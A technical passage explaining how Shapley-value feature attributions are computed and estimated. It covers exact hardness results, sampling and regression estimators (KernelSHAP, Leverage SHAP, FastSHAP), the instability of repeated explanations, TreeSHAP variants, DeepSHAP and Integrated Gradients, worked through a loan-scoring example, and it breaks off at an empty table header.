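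Their example is a circuit that accepts a conference paper if it follows the guidelines and either has a deep theoretical result or, failing that, offers both a new framework and nice applications. Consider an accepted paper that has everything except the deep result. If all 16 combinations of these four features are equally likely, following the guidelines has a Shapley value of 23/64, the framework and the applications have 15/64 each, and the missing result has −9/64. These add up to 11/16, the difference between the circuit's output of 1 for this paper and its average output of 5/16, since it accepts 5 of the 16 combinations.

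Both restrictions are necessary. Every circuit has an equivalent one without AND gates and another without OR gates, so circuits that have to meet only one of the restrictions can represent any formula. Computing their Shapley values is therefore #P-hard.

Shapley values can also be hard to approximate. Consider formulas made of groups of conditions, with AND within each group and OR between groups. A randomized method can estimate the number of solutions to such a formula to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues prove that no such method exists for the Shapley values of these formulas unless the classes NP and RP are equal, which few theorists believe. The proof adds "or $x$" to the end of a formula, where $x$ is a new feature that is true in the explained input. If the original formula is always true, $x$ never makes a difference and its Shapley value is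 zero. Otherwise its value is positive. An estimate within 50% of the true value has to be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so it could be used to decide whether the original formula is always true, which is a hard problem. A longer proof extends the result to formulas without negation whose groups have at most two conditions. Deciding which of two features has the larger Shapley value is also hard for formulas without negation, so ranking features instead of estimating their values does not avoid the problem.

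These results rule out a guaranteed bound on the percentage error, but sampling methods can still guarantee a small absolute error with high probability. An error of 0.01 on a probability scale is usually harmless, even though it is too large to tell a value of zero from one of 0.0001.

Hardness results also describe the worst case as inputs grow. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that solvers routinely handle large instances of some NP-hard problems. A logistic regression with 15 inputs has only 32,768 feature subsets, so a computer can go through them all. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes bounds that provably contain the exact value.

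## How are the values estimated for an arbitrary model?

Analysts who cannot compute Shapley values exactly can estimate them from a sample of the payoffs. The general estimators only need to run the model, so they work for a model of any structure. Researchers measure the computation these estimators require in evaluations, one for each payoff $v(S)$.

### Sampling orders of arrival

A Shapley value is an average over all orders of arrival, so permutation sampling estimates it by averaging over a random sample of orders. For each sampled order, the analyst starts from the baseline, switches the features to the explained input's values one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the output. For the loan applicant and the baseline (0,0,0), the order b, c, a gives the clean record 10 points, the postcode 0 and income 50. A feature's estimated Shapley value is its average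 credit over all $m$ sampled orders.

The credits in each order add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so the estimates satisfy efficiency even after a single order. Chen and colleagues note that walking through a whole order also takes half as many evaluations as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, which samples separately for each feature. The number is halved because each payoff completes one feature's step and begins the next.

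Income's credit is 30 or 50 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 10. The standard error of its average over $m$ orders is therefore $10/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.5 points after 400 orders.

With several baselines, the analyst can draw a new baseline along with each order, so that one sample estimates both averages. If the four kinds of loan applicant are equally likely as baselines, income's credit is 0 in half of the draws, 50 in three eighths and 30 in one eighth. The average is still 22.5, but the standard deviation rises to 23.3, so 400 draws give a standard error of about 1.2. About 95% of the variance now comes from the choice of baseline and the rest from the order.

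### Pairing each order with its reverse

A simple improvement, called antithetic sampling, is to follow each sampled order with its reverse. In the loan example with the baseline (0,0,0), income then comes before the clean record once and after it once. Income is credited with 30 in one order and 50 in the other, so the average over a single pair is exactly 40.

Pairing an order with its reverse works because the whole effect of an interaction between two features is added to the value of whichever feature arrives later. In the reverse order it goes to the other feature, so averaging the two orders splits the effect equally, as Shapley's rule does. One pair therefore gives exact values for any game without interactions among three or more features.

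In the model $x_1x_2x_3$, with ones for the input and zeros for the baseline, the last feature added gets all the credit. The order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse give average credits of 1/2, 0 and 1/2, whereas the Shapley values are 1/3 each. Pairing an order with its reverse (antithetic sampling) still helps, since the variance is half that of two independent orders. But if the output is 1 only when at least two of the three features are present, the middle feature gets all the credit in both orders, so the reverse adds no information and two independent orders would be better. Such cases do not seem to dominate in practice, since Chen and colleagues cite a comparison in which antithetic sampling did almost as well as the best of several more complex schemes.

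### From LIME to KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, the estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, replaces the average over orders with a regression. It grew out of LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had published in 2016. LIME represents the input being explained as a list of ones, one per feature, and creates variations by changing some of them to zeros. It runs the model on the variations, fits a linear regression to the outputs, and uses its coefficients as the explanation. The fit gives more weight to variations close to the original and includes a penalty that keeps the regression simple.

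A regression of this kind has the same additive form as a Shapley explanation. Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would make its coefficients equal to the Shapley values. Their answer uses squared errors, no penalty, and the following weight for a subset $S$ of the $n$ features:

$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of subsets of that size. This formula, the Shapley kernel, gives small and large subsets more weight than medium-sized ones. For the empty set and the full set the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, which means that the regression has to match these two payoffs exactly. The intercept must be $v(\varnothing)$, and the attributions must add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Among all the attributions that meet these two constraints, KernelSHAP looks for those that minimize

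$$\sum_{\varnothing \neq S \neq N} w(S)\left[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\right]^2$$

With three features, a single feature has a weight of $2/(3 \times 1 \times 2) = 1/3$ and a pair has $2/(3 \times 2 \times 1) = 1/3$, so all six intermediate subsets count equally. For the loan score, the attributions must add up to 60, which simplifies the errors. The subset {b, c}, for instance, is worth 10 points more than the baseline, so its error is $10 - \phi_b - \phi_c$. Since $\phi_b + \phi_c = 60 - \phi_a$, this equals $\phi_a - 50$. The six squared errors then add up to

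$$(\phi_a-30)^2 + (\phi_a-50)^2 + (\phi_b-10)^2 + (\phi_b-30)^2 + 2\phi_c^2$$

The minimum is at $\phi_a = 40$, $\phi_b = 20$ and $\phi_c = 0$. These are the Shapley values, and they add up to 60 as required. Without the constraints, a regression that gave all eight payoffs equal weight would find the same coefficients, but its intercept would be 15, so it would predict 75 for an applicant who scored 80.

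The same kernel works for any number of features. In Shapley's formula, the payoff $v(S)$ enters the value of each member of $S$ with the coefficient $1/\left(\binom{n}{|S|}|S|\right)$, and the value of each non-member with $-1/\left(\binom{n}{|S|}(n-|S|)\right)$. If $i$ is a member and $j$ is not, $v(S)$ therefore enters the difference $\phi_i - \phi_j$ with the coefficient

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}}\left(\frac{1}{|S|} + \frac{1}{n-|S|}\right) = \frac{n}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

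This is the Shapley kernel multiplied by $n/(n-1)$. At the minimum of the regression, the weighted errors of the subsets containing $i$ have the same total as those of the subsets containing $j$. Solving that equation for $\phi_i - \phi_j$ gives the same coefficients. The regression and Shapley's formula therefore agree on the difference between any two features' values. Since the values also have the same total under both methods, every value must be the same. Lundberg and Lee discovered while preparing their paper that economists had published an equivalent result in 1988.

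The full regression needs all $2^n$ payoffs. KernelSHAP needs fewer because it samples subsets with probabilities proportional to the kernel and fits the regression only to those. Each sampled payoff contributes to every feature's estimate. Pairing each subset with its complement helps here too. In the loan example, sampling {a} and {b, c} together leaves the terms $(\phi_a-30)^2 + (\phi_a-50)^2$, whose sum is minimized when income's value is exactly 40.

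### Comparing the estimators

The 2017 paper on SHAP compared KernelSHAP with permutation sampling and LIME on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than permutation sampling for the same accuracy, while LIME's results could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

Chen and colleagues ran a broader benchmark in 2022. They explained tree ensembles, for which a specialized algorithm can compute exact values, and measured how quickly each estimator's error fell. On datasets with 10 and 79 features, the error fell fastest for KernelSHAP with paired subsets. On a dataset with 280 features, the best methods sampled each feature separately and used more of their evaluations on features whose contributions varied. Chen and colleagues suspected that this adaptive sampling helps when many features hardly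 matter, because an irrelevant feature contributes zero every time and needs few samples. When they added 100 irrelevant features to the ten-feature dataset, the adaptive methods slowed down the least, as expected.

In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) improved the way KernelSHAP chooses its subsets. They point out that sampling in proportion to the kernel is only a rule of thumb. In regression theory, the recommended approach is to sample in proportion to leverage, a measure of how much a data point can influence the fit. Musco and Witter proved that a subset's leverage in this regression is $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$, which makes every size equally likely. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size from 1 to $n-1$ at random, then a random subset of that size, and reweights the sampled errors to correct for the change in sampling.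 With ten features, subsets of one or nine features make up 22% of the draws, compared with 39% under the kernel.

Leverage SHAP is guaranteed to reach a fixed accuracy with a number of evaluations proportional to $n \log n$, which grows only slightly faster than the number of features $n$. The squared error of the attributions is at most $\epsilon\gamma$ times their squared length. A larger sample reduces $\epsilon$, and $\gamma$ measures how badly an additive function fits the payoffs. For the loan score, $\gamma$ is 1/4, and it would be 0 without the interaction. Another group has since proved guarantees for KernelSHAP itself.

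Musco and Witter tested the methods on eight datasets, again with tree ensembles so that they knew the true values. The table shows the average squared error relative to the squared length of the true attributions, with ten evaluations per feature. The optimized version, from the `shap` library, pairs subsets and avoids some repeated draws.

| Dataset | Plain KernelSHAP | Optimized KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
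|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

Leverage SHAP roughly halves the error of optimized KernelSHAP on average, but most of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP comes from older refinements. Pairing alone reduced the error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more. The errors in the table are squared, so the 0.0139 in the last row corresponds to an error of about 12% of the length of the attribution vector, which could easily change the order of similar features.

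### Approximating the game with a richer model

KernelSHAP approximates the payoffs with a sum of separate effects, so it suffers when there are strong interactions. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, allow a more flexible approximation. They fit a function $h$ to the sampled payoffs and use additivity to divide the problem:

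$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(h) + \phi_i(v-h)$$

If the function $h$ fitted to the payoffs $v$ is a sum of decision trees, a fast algorithm gives its Shapley values exactly. Sampling then only has to estimate a correction, the Shapley values of the remainder $v - h$, and a better fit makes the sampling error smaller. Using the same payoffs to fit $h$ and estimate the correction would bias the correction, because $h$ is more accurate on the payoffs it was fitted to than on others. Cross-fitting avoids this bias by fitting $h$ to one part of the sample, computing the correction from another, and then swapping the two parts.

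Across eight datasets, the tree version's average error was up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. But it needs enough payoffs to train the trees, and with small samples it did worse than KernelSHAP. Its advantage is probably greatest when the explained model is itself made of trees.

*PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for chosen interactions to the regression and recovers the Shapley values from the resulting polynomial. For the loan score, one extra term for income and the clean record together is enough to reproduce the lender's formula exactly. But with thirty features there are already 435 possible terms for pairs, and a regression that includes them all needs at least as many payoffs as it has coefficients.

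The best estimator therefore depends on how many model evaluations are feasible. With about 15 features or fewer, an analyst can often evaluate every subset. With more features and about ten evaluations per feature, paired KernelSHAP or Leverage SHAP is a reasonable default. A fitted tree model becomes attractive when many more evaluations are feasible.

### Words, pixels and long texts

A photograph may have 50,000 pixels, so even ten per pixel would mean half a million evaluations of the model. Analysts usually reduce the number of players instead. When LIME explains an image, as Lundberg and Lee describe it, each player is a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels, and an absent patch takes the average colour of its surroundings. For text, each player can be a word, which the method removes by setting its count to zero. For longer texts, the players can be sentences or paragraphs. A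 document of 15 sentences is then short enough for an exact calculation if the model is fast.

Grouping features changes the set of players, so a group's attribution need not equal the sum of its members' attributions. In the model $x_1x_2x_3$, each feature gets 1/3. If the first two form a group, there are only two players and each gets 1/2. The group therefore gets less than the 2/3 its members had in total, and the third feature gains 1/6 even though nothing about it has changed. An explanation of an image or text should therefore state how the analyst grouped the features.

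Another approach keeps the individual words or pixels but evaluates only coalitions among neighbours. Chen and colleagues describe two such methods, L-Shapley and C-Shapley. They can capture the interaction in "not good" but are biased because they miss interactions between distant parts of the input.

For large language models, each evaluation takes a lot of computation, and the input may contain thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. Five evaluations per token for a 10,000-token document would mean 50,000 runs. Methods that work with very few evaluations per player are therefore especially useful. ProxySPEX, from 2025, also fits decision trees to the payoffs, then keeps only the most influential interactions and computes the Shapley values from those. According to Witter and colleagues, it is more accurate than KernelSHAP with up to about five evaluations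 per player, but less accurate when the number of evaluations is moderate or large. Unlike their own method, it does not converge to the true values as the sample grows. If the same document were grouped into 50 sections, ten evaluations per section would take only 500 runs, but the explanation would be coarser.

### Training a network to output the values

All these estimators start from scratch for each input they explain. Amortized estimators instead train a neural network, the explainer, to output all of an input's attributions in one pass. Training takes a lot of computation, but each explanation afterwards takes almost none, which suits a company that has to explain millions of predictions.

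FastSHAP trains its explainer with KernelSHAP's regression error. At each step it draws an input and some subsets of its features, compares the sum of the explainer's attributions over each subset with that subset's payoff, and adjusts the network to reduce the errors. This training requires no true Shapley values. The explainer's attributions may not add up to the right total, so FastSHAP can spread the gap equally over the features. Suppose the explainer gives the loan applicant 42, 19 and 2 points, which is 3 too many. The correction subtracts 1 from each and returns 41, 18 and 1. The attributions as a whole are now closer to the true 40, 20 and 0, but the value for the clean record is further from 20 than before, and the postcode still gets 1 point instead of 0.

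*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimSHAP, which trains its explainer on rough estimates of the Shapley values. For each input, SimSHAP samples some subsets, computes an estimate from their payoffs, and measures the error as the ordinary squared difference between the explainer's output and that estimate. With only one subset per input, the estimates for the loan applicant's income would be 120, −10, 0, 100, 70 or −40, depending on the subset. Their average is 40, and a network that minimizes squared error learns to predict the average. Zhang and colleagues report that SimSHAP is orders of magnitude faster than sampling methods, with comparable accuracy on tables and images.

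A trained explainer's output doesn't show how wrong an individual explanation is. A sampling method's error shrinks as the analyst takes more samples and can be estimated from their spread, whereas running a trained explainer again returns the same numbers. Chen and colleagues warn that the explainer's estimates are imperfect and vary from one training run to the next. They may also be poor for unusual inputs, which are often the ones people want explained. A sensible precaution is to run a slower estimator on a sample of cases, including unusual ones, and compare the results.

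### Why two explanations of the same case differ

An analyst who repeats an explanation may get different numbers because the estimator sampled different subsets, the background dataset contains different rows, or someone retrained the model. Only the variation from subset sampling is purely computational error. A new background slightly changes the game, and retraining produces a different model, whose correct explanation may also be different.

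Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this variation in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, using four datasets and five kinds of model. They ran KernelSHAP five times for each case with 100 background rows, and separately retrained the models while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer on the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes (fewer than 1,000 cases each), and less on the two large ones (about 45,000 each).

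The experiment did not separately control the sampling of subsets, because the seed meant to fix it had no effect when KernelSHAP could not use every subset. But on three of the datasets, the limit of 1,024 was high enough to include every subset, so only the background can explain why reruns disagreed. The table shows how often two runs disagreed for one type of neural network, a transformer designed for tabular data.

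| Dataset | Features | Subsets used | Different top feature | Different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 1,024 of 65,536 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | all 256 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | all 1,024 | 42.9% | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious payment problems, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced disagreement about the top three features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, disagreement fell to zero once the background contained the whole training set. On German Credit, even with the whole training set as background, about 9–13% of comparisons still disagreed for both types of neural network tested. The background was no longer sampled, so the remaining disagreement presumably comes from sampling subsets of features.

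The attributions moved very little between runs, but many were so close together that small shifts changed the order of the features. A lender who reports the "top three reasons" for a refusal can therefore give different reasons for the same refusal from one run to the next. In one German Credit case, the model gave an applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. One feature, the number of existing credits, ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This case was extreme, and the median applicant had three features that reached the top three in at least four runs.

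Clustering the background rows with k-means made the results much more repeatable, but not more accurate. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, k-means attributions were three to eight times further from the full-background attributions than those from random rows. For the decision tree, 89% of the k-means explanations had a different top three features from the full-background explanation, compared with 6% for random rows. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if every run uses the same simplification.

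### Checking convergence

The analyst can judge the precision of the estimates from their standard errors. Checking whether the attributions add up to the prediction is no use for this, because permutation sampling and KernelSHAP ensure that they do at any sample size. Some software estimates the standard errors while it runs and stops when they fall below a chosen threshold. With antithetic sampling, the analyst should calculate the standard error from the averages of the pairs, because the two orders in a pair are not independent.

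The right threshold depends on what the explanation is used for. To rank features, an analyst needs the standard error of the difference between two attributions. In the loan example without pairing, any overestimate of income's attribution is matched by an equal underestimate of the clean record's, so the standard error of their difference is $20/\sqrt{m}$. The true difference is 20 points, so 100 orders, which give a standard error of 2, are more than enough to determine which feature ranks first. If two features with the same variability were only one point apart, the analyst would need about 1,600 orders to reduce the standard error to half a point.

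Standard errors for sampled subsets do not include the error from the choice of background rows. To measure the two sources of error separately, an analyst can repeat the subset sampling with a fixed background, then draw new backgrounds while using all the subsets or a very large number of them. If the results still change after doubling the number of subsets or background rows, the sample was too small. Fixing the random seed makes a result reproducible, but it hides this variation without reducing it.

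Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting several runs, including the range of each feature's attributions and ranks and how often it reached the top three. This can take days. On a single graphics processor, one run over the 9,000 test cases of the Give Me Some Credit dataset took about 24 hours, so five runs would take about five days. A service that explains every decision could more realistically test the settings on a few hundred cases and report features as tied when their attributions differ by less than the variation between runs.

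## What shortcuts do linear models, trees and neural networks allow?

An analyst who can look inside the model can often improve on the general estimators. Linear models and decision trees allow fast, exact calculation of marginal Shapley values. Neural networks allow fast approximations and, if small enough, bounds that provably contain the exact values.

### Linear models

Take the model $f(x) = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$ and a background dataset. When feature $i$ joins a coalition, its value changes from that of a background row, $z_i$, to that of the explained input, $x_i$, and nothing else changes. The output therefore changes by $w_i(x_i - z_i)$, and the average over the background is $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. The coalition does not appear in this expression, so the feature earns the same credit in every order of arrival, which proves the formula given earlier:

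$$\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$$

The attributions start from the payoff of the empty set, which is the average prediction:

$$\phi_0 = w_0 + \sum_j w_j E[x_j]$$

Lundberg and Lee give the same formula for the attributions, but their corollary uses the intercept, $w_0$, as the reference term. This is correct only if the sum in the last equation is zero, as it is when the analyst has subtracted each feature's mean. Suppose a lender's score is $20 + 50a + 10b$, where $a$ is 1 for applicants with a high income, $b$ is 1 for those with a clean record, and each is 0 otherwise. Half of the applicants have a high income and half have a clean record, so the average score is 50. An applicant who has both gets a score of 80, with 25 points attributed to income and 5 to the clean record. Adding these points to the average gives 80, but adding them to the intercept of 20 gives only 50.

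The derivation uses only the mean of each feature in the background data, so the formula gives exact marginal values even when features are correlated. Lundberg and Lee had to assume independence because they were approximating conditional values, which depend on the correlations.

### How TreeSHAP handles every subset at once

The lender's original formula, with its interaction, can also be written as a decision tree that splits first on income and then on the repayment record. The four leaves hold the scores 20, 30, 50 and 80. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, each split divides the training cases that reach it in half.

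TreeSHAP's path-dependent version needs no background dataset, because it uses the counts of training cases stored in the tree. When a split uses a known feature, it follows the branch that the explained input takes. When the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training cases.

Each leaf's contribution to a payoff is then its value multiplied by one factor for each feature on the path. For an absent feature, the factor is the share of cases that went towards the leaf; for a known feature, it is 1 if the explained input goes towards the leaf and 0 otherwise. For the applicant with a high income and a clean record, the leaf worth 80 contributes 20 to the payoff of the empty set, 40 to the payoff of either feature alone and 80 to the payoff of both.

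A path with 20 different features has more than a million subsets. TreeSHAP avoids listing them by keeping one total for each subset size, in what Sarpong and Commey describe as a polynomial that it passes through the tree. For the leaf worth 80, the polynomial is

$$80\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + y\right)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + y\right) = 20 + 80y + 80y^2$$

Each bracket stands for one feature, with ½ for its absence and $y$ for its presence. The coefficients are the leaf's total contributions to the payoffs of subsets with zero, one and two members. Each extra feature on the path adds one bracket and therefore one coefficient, so a path with 20 features has only 21 coefficients.

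To find income's credit, the algorithm removes income's bracket, which leaves $40 + 80y$. Adding income raises its factor from ½ to 1, so the gain is half of each coefficient, 20 points without the clean record and 40 with it, for an average of 30. The other three leaves contribute 6.25, −11.25 and −2.5 points, which brings income's total to 22.5. The same steps give the clean record 12.5 points.

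TreeSHAP's running time is proportional to $TLD^2$ for an ensemble of $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves each and a maximum depth of $D$. With 100 trees of depth 6 and 64 leaves each, that is about 230,000 steps, even if the model has 30 features, which form more than a billion subsets. The number of features does not appear in the formula because any feature that is not on the path to a leaf is a null player for that leaf.

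### Path-dependent and background TreeSHAP

The background version of TreeSHAP computes marginal values. It compares the explained input with one baseline at a time and works out which features must be present or absent for the prediction to end at a given leaf. At each split on the path to that leaf, the feature must be present if only the explained input's value leads towards the leaf, and absent if only the baseline's value does. If both values do, the feature makes no difference at that split, and if neither does, no subset of features leads to the leaf.

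Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give a simple formula for the credit. Suppose that a leaf of value $w$ requires $p$ features to be present and $q$ to be absent. The features in the first group and those in the second then get, respectively,

$$\frac{w}{p\binom{p+q}{p}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-w}{q\binom{p+q}{q}}$$

For the loan applicant and the baseline (0,0), the four leaves give the Shapley values found at the start:

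| Leaf | Condition for reaching it | Income | Clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | both present | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | income present, record absent | 25 | −25 |
| 30 | record present, income absent | −15 | 15 |
| 20 | both absent | −10 | −10 |
| **Total** | | **40** | **20** |

The two versions of TreeSHAP can agree, as they do in the earlier example where postcode always matches income. Both give 22.5 for income, 12.5 for the clean record and 0 for the postcode. The conditional values give the postcode as much credit as income. The path-dependent version cannot reproduce them because the tree never splits on the postcode, so the tree's counts contain no information about its link with income.

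Even so, Lundberg, Erion and Lee claimed in 2018 that this version computed the conditional expectation exactly. Van den Broeck and colleagues gave a counterexample with six cases, which supports an objection first raised in an online discussion. In the loan example, the six cases are two applicants with neither advantage, one with only a clean record, one with only a high income, and two with both. If the clean record is the only known feature, the correct conditional payoff is 63.3, the average score of the three applicants who have one. The algorithm reaches the income split first and gives each branch a weight of one half, because half of all six applicants have a high income, so it computes a payoff of 55.

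The layout of the tree matters too. A tree that splits on the repayment record before income can make exactly the same predictions and still produce different path-dependent values. For the applicant with both advantages, the six-case dataset gives these results:

| Method | Income | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, income split first | 24.17 | 9.17 |
| Path-dependent, record split first | 17.50 | 15.83 |
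| Marginal | 21.67 | 11.67 |
| Conditional | 20.00 | 13.33 |

All four rows add up to the same 33.33 points. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that path-dependent values can differ between equivalent trees, but say the path-dependent version is the most widely used because it is fast. An analyst who uses it to compare two models could mistake a difference in tree layout for a difference in behaviour.

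In 2020 Lundberg and colleagues published a polynomial-time algorithm for background datasets as well, and the `shap` package now offers both versions. However, Nadel and Wettenstein point out that if the background dataset has more than 100 rows, the package uses only the first 100, even though the user hasn't asked for this. If the rows are sorted by date or outcome, the first 100 may be a poor sample.

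### Faster algorithms for trees

The 2020 background algorithm compares every explained case with every background row, which is very slow when there are millions of each. A background row affects a leaf's credit only through which splits on the path would send it towards that leaf, and a path with six splits has at most 64 combinations of these. Nadel and Wettenstein's method, Woodelf, therefore counts the rows with each combination once and then works with the counts.

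Nadel and Wettenstein tested it on network-intrusion data with about 3 million cases to explain, 4.9 million background rows and 127 features. The model had 100 trees of depth 6.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| `shap` package, algorithm of 2020 | 8 years (estimate) |
| Graphics-processor version of 2022 | 3 months (estimate) |
| PLTreeShap, 2023 | 44 minutes |
| Woodelf, ordinary processor | 162 seconds |
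| Woodelf, graphics processor | 16 seconds |

PLTreeShap, which preceded Woodelf, made the largest improvement by removing the need to compare every pair of rows. Woodelf's preparatory work grows exponentially with tree depth, so other methods may be faster for deep trees or small datasets.

Wettenstein and colleagues instead sped up the path-dependent version, using the fact that a Shapley value is an average over probabilities. If every other feature is present independently with probability $p$, a feature's expected marginal contribution depends on $p$, and the Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. (Fixing $p$ at one half gives the Banzhaf value.) For income and the leaf worth 80, the expected contribution is $20 + 20p$, which averages 30, as before.

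The expected contribution at each leaf is a polynomial in $p$, so a computer can calculate the average from its values at a few well-chosen points. Eight points were enough in practice to match the precision of the software's output, even for very deep trees. On twelve models built with XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles, the method was between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. For a model with 10,000 trees, the time to explain 1,000 cases fell from 52 seconds to less than 6.

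The new method also avoids a numerical problem in TreeSHAP, which subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel and so magnifies rounding errors. On the most difficult of the twelve models, TreeSHAP became unstable once the trees were more than 32 levels deep, and its attributions no longer added up correctly. In May 2026 Wettenstein and colleagues reported that the new method would replace TreeSHAP in the XGBoost release after version 3.2.0. The `shap` package calls XGBoost's own code for path-dependent values, so its users would benefit without changing their programs.

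Speed matters most for very deep trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) measured running times on five text-classification ensembles with up to 181,000 leaves and depths of up to 100. TreeSHAP took between 27 and 1,707 milliseconds per case, while Linear TreeSHAP (2022) took between 7 and 87. But Wettenstein and colleagues warn that Linear TreeSHAP is also numerically unstable, so a user should check that its attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline.

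### DeepSHAP's layer-by-layer rule

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. A typical unit computes a weighted sum and applies an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Shapley values are hard to compute for the whole network but often easy for one component. Lundberg and Lee's DeepSHAP computes them for each component and combines the results. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that used rules of thumb for the components.

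DeepSHAP first runs the network on the input being explained and on the baseline, recording the values at every unit. For each component, it divides each input's Shapley value by that input's change from the baseline to get a multiplier, which acts as a slope. It then works backwards from the output, multiplying the multipliers along each route through the network and adding up the routes, as in the chain rule. Finally, it multiplies each feature's total by that feature's change from the baseline.

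A network with a single unit illustrates DeepSHAP's approximation. Its output is $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the baseline is (0,0) and the explained input is (1,1). The weighted sum rises from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, so the ReLU's multiplier is 2/3. The sum's multipliers are its weights, 2 and 1, so DeepSHAP gives 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 to $x_1$ and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 to $x_2$.

The exact Shapley values are 3/2 and 1/2. The first feature adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, while the second feature adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. DeepSHAP replaces the ReLU with a straight line of slope 2/3, which is accurate for the two inputs it evaluates but not for the subsets in between. For example, setting only $x_2$ to 1 brings the weighted sum to 0, where the ReLU's output is still 0. Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as exact for linear and ReLU layers with a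 single baseline, but this unit is a counterexample. Checking the total does not reveal the error, because both sets of values add up to 2.

Lundberg and Lee's derivation assumes that the features are independent and that the network is close to linear, and it uses the average input as the baseline. They improve on DeepLIFT for units that output the largest of their inputs, by computing exact Shapley values for $M$ inputs in time proportional to $M^2$ instead of $M2^M$. For example, if the inputs are 5, 4 and 0 and their baselines are all zero, the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0.

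### Integrated Gradients

Shapley values come from changing one feature at a time, whereas Integrated Gradients changes all the features together, in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the explained input $x$. It credits each feature with the part of the output's change that comes from the feature's own slope:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

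In the lender's formula, with the baseline (0,0), the slope for income is $30 + 20t$ at a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline, and the slope for the clean record is $10 + 20t$. These slopes average 40 and 20, which equal the Shapley values. The two methods can differ only when an interaction is curved in at least one of its features.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ for the function $f = a^2b$, with a baseline of (0,0) and an explained input of (1,1). At the point $(t,t)$ on the line between them, the slopes are $2t^2$ for $a$ and $t^2$ for $b$, so Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output stays at zero until both features have changed from 0 to 1. To see where the 2/3 comes from, write the function as $a \times a \times b$. If each factor were a separate player, each would get 1/3, and two of the three belong to $a$.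 In effect, Integrated Gradients cuts every feature into many tiny pieces and treats the pieces as players. Game theorists call the result the Aumann–Shapley value.

This makes sense for a quantity that can change gradually, such as a temperature, but less sense for a yes-or-no feature. If $a$ can only be 0 or 1, then $a^2b$ and $ab$ make identical predictions, but Integrated Gradients credits $a$ with 2/3 for the first formula and 1/2 for the second.

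For a neural network, one backward pass computes the output's slope with respect to every feature at a point on the line. An analyst can approximate the integral with a few dozen points, and this number need not grow with the number of features. Decision trees are unsuitable because their output changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. In the ReLU example, both slopes are zero for the first third of the line and then 2 and 1 for the rest, so Integrated Gradients also gives 4/3 and 2/3.

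### Provable bounds for neural networks

*Verified SHAP* adapts techniques for proving that a network behaves safely for a whole range of inputs. The simplest one passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. If both features of the ReLU unit can range from 0 to 1, the weighted sum is between −1 and 2, so the output is between 0 and 2.

The method applies such bounds to whole groups of coalitions. In the loan example with the baseline (0,0), income adds between 30 and 50 points to every coalition, so its Shapley value must lie in that range. To narrow the range, the method splits the coalitions into those without the clean record, where income always adds 30, and those with it, where income always adds 50. Each group has half the total weight, so the value is exactly 40, and the method doesn't need to split the groups again by postcode. A group defined by $r$ features that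 must be present and $s - r$ that must be absent has a total weight of $1/\left((s+1)\binom{s}{r}\right)$, so the method doesn't have to list its members.

The table shows median times for ten cases per dataset, with 100 background rows. "Within 10%" means the midpoint of the bounds is guaranteed to differ from the true value by at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of memory or took more than ten minutes.

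| Dataset | Features | Going through all subsets | Bounds within 10% | Bounds within 1% | Exact values from bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
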